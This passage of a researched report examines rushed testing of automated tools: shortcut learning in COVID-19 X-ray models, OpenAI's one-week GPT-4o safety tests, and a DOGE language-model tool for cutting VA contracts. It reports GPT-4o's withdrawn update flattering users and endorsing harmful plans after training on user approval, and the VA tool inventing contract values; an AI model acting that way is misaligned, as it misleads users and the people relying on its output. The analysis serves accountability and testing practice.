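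The review did find eight prognostic models that performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias. Four were the Qcovid models, which predict hospital admission and death in the UK general population. Models for the general population drew on far more data than those for hospital patients, with a median sample of over 1.6 million people.

### How a model can learn the hospital instead of the disease

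A model trained to tell two groups of images apart will use any difference that separates them, whether or not it has medical meaning. Researchers call this shortcut learning. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested COVID-19 models for it in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their paper, like the review by Roberts and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

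Researchers assembled two collections of chest X-rays. The first imitated the data used to build popular published models, in which infected and uninfected patients came from completely different sources. The second drew both groups from the same region of Spain, which seemed a fairer comparison.

| Collection | Infected patients | Uninfected patients |
|---|---|---|
| First | 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites | 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital |
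| Second | 1,596 X-rays from several hospitals in the Valencia region | 96,270 X-rays from one hospital in Valencia |

The team removed unsuitable X-ray views and then trained neural networks on one collection at a time, using a standard design from the published papers. They held back some patients' X-rays for an internal test and used the other collection for an external test. They measured performance by the AUC, which is the same as the C index for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

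The models scored about 0.99 on held-back X-rays from the collection they were trained on, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other collection. Guessing scores 0.5, so their advantage over guessing fell by about half, from 0.49 to between 0.20 and 0.26. The models trained on the Spanish collection failed in the same way, although both groups in that collection came from the same region.

To see why the internal test missed the fault, suppose that every infected patient's X-ray has an "R" in one typeface and every uninfected patient's has it in another. X-rays often carry such letters to mark the left or right side of the body. A model that relies only on the typeface could classify 3,000 held-back images without an error, because they come from the same two sources as the training images. By the rule of three, that would put its error rate below 0.1%. More internal testing would only have made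 the misleading result look more certain. External validation exposes the fault because the typeface no longer indicates whether a patient is infected. At a new hospital that uses the same typeface on all X-rays, the model would give every patient the same answer.

DeGrave and colleagues showed that real models relied on such details. Their maps of the parts of each image that most affected the diagnosis often highlighted the side markers, image corners or diaphragm as well as the lungs. They then swapped the side markers on X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient. After the swap, the model's odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 were about a million times higher. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

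DeGrave and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so model size did not explain it. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish patients as infected only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the X-ray. The models had probably learned some real signs of disease too, but the researchers concluded that these accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

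The team had rebuilt the models from published descriptions because researchers usually shared instructions instead of the trained models, DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*). Their experiment therefore tested a common method, not the exact models in the papers. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports a similar result for DarkCovidNet, CoroNet and COVID-Net. All three had AUCs above 0.93 on familiar data, but their performance dropped steeply on outside images, and they couldn't separate the diagnoses in realistic hospital data. DarkCovidNet correctly labelled one X-ray as COVID-19 with 94% confidence, but it had focused on bone and soft tissue.

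External validation can miss shortcuts that work in more than one place. Radiographers often X-ray very ill patients from the front, because these patients can't easily get into position for the usual view from behind. A model could use the front view as a sign of severe disease at every hospital and pass external validation without using any information from the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore recommend checking what a model relies on as well as how well it scores.

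These faults were already known. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had examined the problem using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, and DeGrave and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model can detect pneumonia from differences in the text on an image. Machine-learning researchers often judge a model on held-back data from the same collection, so many teams might have skipped external validation even without an emergency. Computing time was not a major obstacle, since each of DeGrave's main models took about five hours to train. Images of infected patients from other hospitals were much harder to obtain in the first months of the pandemic, and a team that waited for them would have published later.

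### The tools that reached hospitals

The clearest case of shortened testing in hospitals involved the Deterioration Index, which Epic, a maker of patient-record software, had built before the pandemic. The index combines age, vital signs and laboratory results into a single score of how likely a patient is to get worse. Hospitals began using it for COVID-19 patients, whose illness its designers could not have studied.

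According to OR Manager's *AI system used to predict decline in critically ill COVID-19 patients* (2020), hospitals would normally spend weeks or months testing such a tool on hundreds of patients and refining it, but the pandemic left no time for that. The Lown Institute's *Hospitals are using AI to predict the decline of Covid-19 patients* describes hospitals shortening a validation process of months or years to a couple of weeks. These sources document the shortened testing directly, whereas for most of the research models it is inferred from the quality of the papers.

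Epic reported that 21 organisations were using its deterioration index for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients, and that a study from six health systems had shown it could identify those who might decline. OR Manager mentions warnings of up to 40 hours before a life-threatening event. This evidence came largely from the seller and its customers, though a doctor with a full ward could reasonably prefer an imperfect warning to none. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* describes the index as widely used during the pandemic, in a system that more than 100 US hospitals had installed, but not independently evaluated. The paper, published in July 2021, aimed to provide an independent evaluation using patients admitted between March and May 2020.

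The image-reading models probably had much less influence on care. At least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where DeGrave's team worked, said it was unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought doctors rarely or never used such models in clinical care, because they usually relied on PCR tests and hospitals feared liability. Wynants and colleagues add that some hospitals used prediction models that nobody had described in a scientific paper, so no review could assess them.

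Neither review identifies a patient harmed by one of these tools, but a false negative could send an infectious patient to an ordinary ward, and a low risk score could delay intensive care. Few hospitals kept records that would reveal such an error, because doctors combined the score with everything else they knew about a patient. Wasted effort is better documented than patient harm. Wynants and colleagues describe hundreds of similar models and very few independent studies comparing them on the same data.

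### A drug trial that was both fast and thorough

British researchers faced the same emergency and had reliable answers within three months. The RECOVERY trial, which tested possible COVID-19 treatments on hospital patients, began recruiting nine days after its organisers submitted the plan, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that the first patient joined on 19 March 2020 and that the trial had enrolled 11,303 people at 176 hospitals by 8 June.

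The trial's organisers randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of four drugs. They kept the procedure simple so that busy hospitals could enrol many kinds of patient, and they could stop testing a drug as soon as its effect was clear. Because the trial gathered evidence about the drugs while patients received them, hospitals didn't have to choose between treating patients and testing the drugs.

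The first major result was that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors and others had promoted widely, did not help and was probably harmful. Eleven days later, on 16 June, the organisers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports a comparison of 2,104 patients on dexamethasone with 4,321 on usual care. Among patients on ventilators, the drug cut the death rate by about a third.

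Random assignment also protected the trial from the fault that spoiled the X-ray models. The treated and untreated patients came from the same hospitals over the same weeks, so differences between hospitals could not be mistaken for an effect of the drug. Because patients were pooled in one trial, the dexamethasone comparison included 6,425 people, while the typical prognostic model in the living review used data from 414.

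The comparison is limited because RECOVERY tested drugs that doctors already knew how to use and counted deaths within 28 days, an outcome that is hard to get wrong. It also had the support of a national research network, according to *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, while many modelling teams had only public images. Still, hospitals could have tested diagnostic models in a similar way by running them on every new patient, hiding the output from doctors and comparing it with later PCR results. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each participating hospital should contribute both infected and uninfected patients, which would have removed the easiest shortcut.

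### External validation since the pandemic

Recent results appear better. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies published between 2022 and 2025 that report both internal and external scores. On outside scans, a prostate cancer detector's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91, and a bone tumour classifier's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. These drops are far smaller than those DeGrave and colleagues measured. But six studies are a tiny sample of medical AI, and teams whose models do poorly on outside data may be less likely to publish the comparison.

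One of the six shows how a repair can improve a model's performance on outside data. A model that finds multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans scored 0.84 on outside scans after ordinary training, and 0.93 when its developers added artificially generated training images. An internal test alone might not have shown that the added images were needed.

Shortcut learning is still an obstacle to using models in new hospitals, according to *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a way to estimate how a model will perform elsewhere when no outside data are available. Such an estimate could help a team in the position of the early COVID-19 researchers, although it is weaker evidence than a test at another hospital.

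The review of six studies also includes a COVID-19 model that distinguishes the disease from influenza and healthy lungs on CT scans. It scored 0.91 on familiar data and 0.90 on outside data. Its developers published it in 2022, well after the shortage of PCR tests had passed.

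## GPT-4o: a one-week safety test and a withdrawn update, 2024–2025

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a commercial reason to hurry in the spring of 2024 because Google was about to present new AI features. OpenAI unveiled its GPT-4o model on 13 May, the day before Google's developer conference, after its staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic dangers into about a week. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged harmful ideas, then withdrew it within days.

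Even a member of the testing team admitted that time was short before GPT-4o's launch, but it is unclear whether the short test missed anything. OpenAI described the fault in the later update in detail, along with the test that would have caught it, but mentioned no deadline.

### The May 2024 launch

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. Its rules for doing so, the Preparedness Framework, covered four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and a model's ability to act on its own. Staff ran evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, and rated the risk in each category. OpenAI could not release a model rated "high" until safeguards lowered the rating to "medium" or below. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply these rules.

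A July 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, reprinted by the Sun Journal, cited three people familiar with the launch. They said some safety staff had felt pressure to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, and that the company had invited employees to the launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, many of whom still expected the model to pass.

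Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, put the testing time at nine days and described working days of more than 20 hours. Their source said that safety teams had pleaded with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier releases at their request, but this time she said the date couldn't move. According to the article, the team had not finished or verified all its tests by launch day, though it had preliminarily judged the model safe to release.

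OpenAI told the *Post* that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It told Kahn and colleagues that only its safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

A representative of the testing team, speaking anonymously, told the *Post* that a week was enough to complete the tests. He said the team had rehearsed them in the preceding weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

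The fallback plan was a sensible way to handle a fixed date, because OpenAI could have responded to a bad result by changing what it launched, without cancelling the event. But the plan could work only if someone checked the results before launch. The representative acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and that he had warned the company's safety advisers to expect little time to analyse the results. Because he was defending the tests, his admission is better evidence of haste than anonymous critics' complaints.

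The model's rating for persuasion remained in dispute. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report that the company published three months after the launch, rates the model as borderline medium for persuasion and low for the other three dangers. In the test of written persuasion, the model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. According to Kahn and colleagues' source, a researcher found after the launch that the right rating might be "high", which would have barred the release. OpenAI replied that the higher scores came from a flaw in the later tests. A second round of testing might have settled the question before the launch.

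The system card also shows that OpenAI's testing went beyond the single week of evaluations for catastrophic risks. Over 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried successive versions of the model from early March to late June. Much of their work concerned the new voice features, which OpenAI held back at launch.

Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, tested the text version only after its release. METR gave the model 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase in ability over the older GPT-4. Apollo Research thought it unlikely that GPT-4o could deceive its overseers with catastrophic results. Both findings support the testing team's judgement. But if they had been alarming, OpenAI would have learned of the danger when the public was already using the model.

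OpenAI told the *Post* it would allow more time in future. Kahn and colleagues report that it released its next major model, o1, that September over the objections of staff who thought it wasn't ready. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee said the release demonstrated "rigorous evaluations". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relays a report that testers of later models had "just days" to test them.

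### The April 2025 update

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each one, it trained the model on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes several answers to a request, an automatic process scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

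The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback from users, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two published accounts, gives the company's early assessment that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

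OpenAI says the new version not only complimented users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it also endorsed harmful ideas. The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks before release.

| Check before release | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations: fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
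| Safety evaluations, mostly concerned with malicious users | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

Expert testers were uneasy about the update, but its scores were good. OpenAI released it because users had responded positively, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers' warning was vague. Some of them were more worried about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Still, the company could have postponed the release to find out what was bothering the testers. A delay would have done users little harm, since they already had a working version of GPT-4o.

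OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline or a rival in either of its accounts. Making a major update every two or three months may have made the company reluctant to hold one back, but that is an inference. The accounts are much better evidence that OpenAI relied on the wrong measurements than that it lacked time to test.

OpenAI also had months to develop a better test. In its August 2024 system card, it reported that some early testers spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it, using phrases such as "This is our last day together", and said it would study emotional reliance further. When it released the update more than eight months later, its research on reliance and on models that mirror their users was still not part of the release process.

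Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework about a week before the update and removed persuasion from the dangers it covers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the revision overall but complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given further training. Tests under the old rules might not have caught the fault either, because the persuasion tests for GPT-4o had measured changes in political opinion, and a model can flatter people without changing their opinions.

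OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with a user's message, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

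The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but praised the second, comparing it to a good engineering report on a service failure. The second account is unusually frank about a decision the company got wrong. But it is OpenAI's own analysis, and outsiders cannot rerun the training to check which change caused the problem.

### Why approval scores can miss the fault

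Suppose a company tries an update on a small group of users and counts how often they approve of the replies. In 98% of conversations, users want help with ordinary tasks, and in the other 2% they describe a harmful plan that the best reply would question. The old version usually questions the plan, which annoys some users, while the new version tends to praise it.

| Conversation | Share of conversations | Approval of old version | Approval of new version |
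|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 98% | 80% | 83% |
| Harmful plan | 2% | 60% | 90% |
| All conversations | 100% | 79.6% | 83.1% |

Overall approval rises by 3.5 percentage points, so the update looks like a clear improvement. The dangerous conversations are too few to affect the average much. Even if approval in those conversations had fallen from 60% to 30%, overall approval would still have risen, to 81.9%. In the table, the dangerous replies also push the average up, because people often like being told they are right. A trial with ten times as many users would measure approval more precisely but still would not reveal the fault.

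A user can press the thumbs-up button seconds after reading a reply, but the consequences of following bad advice may take weeks to appear. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI also trained the update with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then relied partly on the same kind of ratings to judge it in the user trial. A model trained to get approval should get more of it in a trial, whether or not its answers have improved. Many COVID-19 models that read chest X-rays had a related problem, because researchers tested them on images from the same sources as the training data.

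A direct test for flattery could have been small, with no need for thousands of users. A team could write 50 messages describing harmful plans, send them to both versions and have someone other than the user judge the replies. If the old version endorsed 10% of the plans and the new one 60%, the expected result would be 5 endorsements against 30. To run such a test, somebody has to decide in advance that flattery is a fault worth measuring.

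### What OpenAI promised

In its two accounts, OpenAI undertook to:

- add evaluations of sycophancy to its release process;
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them exactly and user trials looked good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let volunteers try some updates before general release;
- improve its offline evaluations and user trials, and test more thoroughly whether models follow its Model Spec, the published description of how they should behave;
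- change its training methods and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- offer users a choice of personalities.

OpenAI has kept at least some of these promises. Its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, includes measurements of sycophancy, the fault the company had missed. It also added a choice of preset personalities to ChatGPT that month.

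OpenAI's promise to block releases over bad behaviour matters more, but it is harder to check. Outsiders can see that a new version has appeared, but they rarely learn whether testers objected to it or whether the company has held back another version. A published sycophancy score wouldn't show whether OpenAI is keeping the promise either, because the company could still release a model despite a warning, as it did in April 2025.

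### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the GPT-4o launch forward to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI had done "a week of testing instead of months of testing".

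The Raines also allege that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT originally had instructions to refuse to discuss the subject. Five days before the GPT-4o launch, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the model to stay in such conversations and give users space to feel heard, without encouraging self-harm. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. If these allegations are true, longer testing might not have helped much, because the company had chosen the behaviour.

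OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam's death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

Other families and users have since sued. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California (2026) grouped 12 cases, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The petition to group the cases alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing". The court's order doesn't decide whether the allegations are true.

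Two further complaints, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), allege that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into one week. Both quote the insider who spoke to the *Post* about the launch party, so they don't independently confirm the earlier reporting on this point. The *Post* reported that the evaluations took a week, but not that OpenAI had planned to spend months on them.

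Florida also sued OpenAI in June, and eight state attorneys general did so on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims and rushing from one release to the next without enough testing. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI wanted to make users dependent on the models. Tech Justice Law (2026) expects three more private suits, filed the same week, to join the California group.

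To link the short test to these harms, the plaintiffs would need to show that a longer one would have revealed the danger. The compressed evaluations covered weapons, hacking, autonomous action and political persuasion. More months of the same tests might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would talk to a suicidal teenager. OpenAI's outside testers examined self-harm, but in the separate exercise that began in March. The faults alleged in the Raine case also developed over thousands of exchanges, which are hard to reproduce in testing before release.

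A more plausible link is that a later launch would have given OpenAI time to follow up the early signs of emotional attachment. But the company had most of a year after the launch to do that work and still hadn't made it part of its release process. This suggests that OpenAI gave the problem too low a priority, which a few more weeks in May 2024 would not necessarily have changed.

### What the rollback could repair

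OpenAI was able to restore the old version in about a day because it runs ChatGPT on its own computers. If it had released the model for download, it could not have recalled the copies. Within three days, public use had also revealed a fault that the earlier checks had missed, which supports OpenAI's argument that such use helps it find subtle problems.

However, OpenAI could have found this fault during the small user trial, when it affected far fewer people. The company saw that users liked the update and released it to everyone.

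ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 1,000 described a harmful plan in a given week, that would be 500,000 people, or about 70,000 a day. Most might have ignored the model's encouragement, and nobody has published a count of those who came to harm. But withdrawing the update could not reverse any decisions users had already made because of that encouragement, such as leaving a job or breaking with a relative.

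The rollback also did not fix any faults GPT-4o may have had before the update, because it only restored an earlier version. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, almost two weeks before OpenAI began releasing the update, so the update cannot explain his death. His parents' case concerns the model's earlier design and the instructions it was already following.

GPT-4o was also difficult to withdraw because some people had become attached to it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

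## A contract-cutting tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, 2025

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for veterans, and relies on private contractors for services ranging from nursing-home care to boiler maintenance. In March 2025, under a presidential deadline, a software engineer at the department built an AI tool to identify contracts the VA could cancel. He finished the first version on his second day on the job.

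The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group then led by Elon Musk. He had founded an online sales company and had no experience of government or health care. The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained his code and his instructions to the model, and published its findings, with his comments, in June 2025. Lavingia gave his own account in a diary, *DOGE Days*. Outsiders can therefore examine this tool much more closely than OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o.

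### The 30-day deadline

President Donald Trump set the deadline in an order of 26 February 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025). The order gave each federal agency head 30 days to review the agency's contracts and grants, and to end or change them where appropriate to reduce spending. The review was therefore due on 28 March. Lavingia started on 17 March, with 11 days left. "That's not possible — you have 90,000 contracts," he told ProPublica, and said that even with code "it's not really possible".

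The order set a deadline, but it excluded spending that an agency head judged critical and let agency heads exempt other contracts in writing after consulting DOGE and the White House budget office. The VA's secretary, Doug Collins, could have used these provisions to allow a slower review of the contracts that hospitals depend on.

The department also had a large contracting staff. The GAO, which audits for Congress, counted 3,050 contracting officials there on 1 April 2025 (*Veterans Affairs*, 2026). If they had split the 90,000 contracts equally, each would have had about 30 to review, or between one and two per working day over the full 30 days. That would have been demanding on top of their usual work, but not impossible. When Lavingia arrived, 19 of the 30 days had passed.

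### How the tool reached a verdict

Lavingia's program sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract file's text (a few pages) to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It first told the model to extract ten details, including the supplier's name, a description of the work and the "total contract value", and to write "Not found" for anything missing. It then sent the same pages again and told the model to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for a contract the department could cancel. He then gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top.

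Cutting the text at 10,000 characters kept it within the model's limit. Other OpenAI models accepted more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract.

ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the prompt, the written instructions to the model. These were its main rules:

| Kind of contract | Verdict |
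|---|---|
| Direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse (level 0) | Keep |
| Necessary consultants whose work VA staff can't take over (level 1) | Keep |
| Medical products and maintenance of critical medical equipment | Keep |
| Audits, safety inspections and compliance reviews | Keep |
| Work "multiple layers removed from veterans care" (level 2 and above) | Munchable |
| Work that VA employees could easily do | Munchable |
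| "Soft services", such as data management and consulting | Munchable |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion programmes | Munchable |
| Modifications of existing contracts | No verdict |

The prompt didn't define what made a consultant necessary, or how to count the layers between a service and a patient. Some of its rules also conflicted. It protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment but listed "healthcare technology management" as munchable, although hospitals commonly use that term for looking after their equipment. Another line required the model to distinguish clinical from psychosocial support but didn't specify which to keep.

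Lavingia also gave the model no information about how the VA operates or which contracts federal law requires. The model flagged more than 500 contracts as work that VA employees could do, but the department couldn't hire people to do it because of a hiring freeze, which Lavingia acknowledged.

### Invented values and a wrong verdict

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Adding up these values would have exposed the problem, because they total about $37.4 billion, more than half the value of all the VA's roughly 90,000 contracts. The VA had put that value at just over $67 billion in a press release reprinted as WeSalute's *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts*.

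In some cases the program gave the model an outdated version of a contract, and in others the model picked up an unrelated number from the page. Lavingia could have taken the correct values from public databases such as USASpending. Waldo Jaquith, who once oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury Department, said of the method Lavingia chose, "It's faster, but it's less accurate." Lavingia told ProPublica that VA staff later corrected the values.

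The model's verdicts were also unreliable. It flagged contracts for internet service at VA offices because it classed them as too far removed from patients. It flagged many audit and compliance contracts as soft services, although they were exempt under the prompt. It also flagged a core part of the VA's own system for managing contracts. ProPublica found these mistakes by examining individual contracts and didn't calculate an overall error rate.

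One of the flagged contracts paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, at VA medical centres that included three sites in Maryland. Its text called the lifts "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The model reached its verdict as follows:

1. In the first pass, it looked for the ten details and entered "Not found" for every one.
2. In the second pass, it found no evidence of "direct clinical support" and continued by "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services".
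3. Administrative support counted as munchable, so it flagged the contract.

The prompt already had a rule protecting the maintenance of critical medical equipment, which should have saved this contract. The description of the lifts may have come after the 10,000-character cut, or the program may have failed to extract the text from the file. Either way, someone should have opened the contract when the result came back blank. The prompt let the model answer "Not found" for a missing detail but not for the verdict, and the model treated the lack of information as a reason to cancel.

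### A pilot that would have fitted the deadline

DOGE staff had begun their own cycle of testing, fixing and retesting the tool. The prompt includes three clarifications "based on past analysis errors", which Lavingia thought were probably added after a colleague found an earlier run not "aggressive enough". All three make more contracts munchable, so they address only contracts the tool had failed to flag. Neither Lavingia nor the VA has described any comparison of the tool's results with the judgments of people who knew the contracts.

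Even a small comparison would have been useful. If one flag in five was wrong, an expert who read 20 flagged contracts chosen at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.8²⁰). At half an hour per contract, this review would have taken ten hours.

For a larger pilot, the VA could have used contracts that its staff had already judged. On 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia started, the VA announced that it had reviewed nearly 2,000 professional services contracts and would cancel 585. Suppose a team had run the tool on 90 of the contracts the VA had decided to cancel and 210 it had decided to keep. If the tool had flagged 72 of the 90 and 21 of the 210, the pilot would have shown that it finds 80% of the contracts reviewers would cancel and wrongly flags 10% of those they would keep.

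The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how much waste there is. The second row of this table applies the same two rates to a group with far less waste.

| Group | Reviewers would cancel | Reviewers would keep | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot of 300 contracts | 90 | 210 | 72 | 21 | 23% |
| 1,000 contracts of all kinds | 50 | 950 | 40 | 95 | 70% |

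These figures are invented, but Lavingia's later impressions suggest that the second row is more realistic. In Michigan Public's *Former DOGE engineer says he was 'surprised'* (2025), he said he had been "pretty surprised, actually, at how efficient the government was".

The pilot could also have checked the extracted values against public records and counted the contracts for which the model found nothing. The VA had made its earlier decisions in a hurry too, so it would have been better for two contracting officers to judge each contract again from the full text. Their disagreements would have shown how accurate a tool could be expected to be. At half an hour per reading, 600 readings would have taken 20 people two days.

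Delay costs money when a contract is wasteful. Lavingia's diary reproduces a post about a contract that had cost the VA about $380,000 a month, or nearly $90,000 a week, for minor website changes. One employee then took over the work, which needed about ten hours a week. But the department could have ended such obvious cases by hand while it tested the tool on the rest.

Lavingia partly blamed the tool's flaws on a lack of time and proper tools. That is a fair explanation for the first version, which he wrote in a day or two on a government laptop on which he couldn't install ordinary programming software, but a weaker one for the period after the deadline. By 1 April, according to his diary, his assigned work, including the contracts, "didn't take up much of my time", and he had begun working on chatbots. He stayed until 9 May and also put a more finished version of the contract tool on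 the VA's cloud system. He could probably have found time in those weeks for a pilot. Jaquith thought AI was "absolutely the wrong tool" for the job. If so, more time would have helped mainly by giving the VA evidence to justify abandoning the tool.

### Human review in place of testing

Lavingia's main defence is that the tool only produced a list for other people to check. He told ProPublica that the VA ended no contracts "without human review", and that he would never recommend that someone "run my code and do what it says". The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica that career experts responsible for the contracts, contracting officials and senior leaders took part in "careful and methodical multilevel reviews". He also said the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it couldn't do itself, without a contingency plan.

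The defence is partly convincing, because a hospital manager would recognise at once that ceiling lifts need maintenance. But the manager also needs time to read the contract and a way to stop its cancellation.

The most detailed evidence about time comes from before the tool existed. VA employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had little time to defend contracts DOGE picked out earlier in 2025, and one recalled having only a few hours. An internal email limited each defence to 255 characters. The two sentences in the ceiling-lift contract that explain what the lifts are for total about 190 characters, so an employee could have defended that contract within the limit, but with little room to explain who else could do the work. Executive Gov (2025) says employees could stop a cancellation they thought would harm services. Cancellation was therefore the default, and a contract could end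 because nobody had time to object.

The VA's inspector general later examined the cancellations. Heckman (2026), in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, reports that the department generally followed the rules for ending contracts despite the strict deadlines. A reviewer with eight hours for 200 contracts would have 2.4 minutes for each, enough to read about 600 words, which is less than the tool itself read. Such a reviewer would have to rely on the model's summary and reasons, and Jaquith warned that AI produces "convincing looking answers that are frequently wrong".

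Thorough review has limits too. If 70% of 2,000 flags were wrong, as in the second row of the table, and reviewers caught nine in ten of those 1,400 errors, the department would still cancel 140 contracts by mistake. Unless somebody records which flags the reviewers reject, the department also won't learn how often the tool is wrong or what to fix. A pilot would have provided that information before the list reached the reviewers.

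### Cancelled, restored and never cancelled

The best-documented reversals of hasty cancellations happened before Lavingia joined the department and did not involve his tool. In late February 2025, Collins announced the cancellation of hundreds of contracts that he said were for things like "PowerPoint slides and meeting minutes". Two members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025), a Democrat and an independent who opposed the cuts, described what followed in a letter to the inspector general. A leaked list of more than 870 contracts included some for suicide prevention and for processing disability claims. VA leaders paused some cancellations, restored dozens of contracts within days, and on 3 March announced a shorter list of 585.

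ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list that the VA had cancelled by June. One maintained a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, another provided blood-sample analysis for a research project, and a third helped measure and improve nursing care. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, reporters confirmed the cancellations through public contracting websites and then looked for people who knew what the contracts did. These findings show that the VA ended contracts the tool flagged, but not that it ended them because of the tool.

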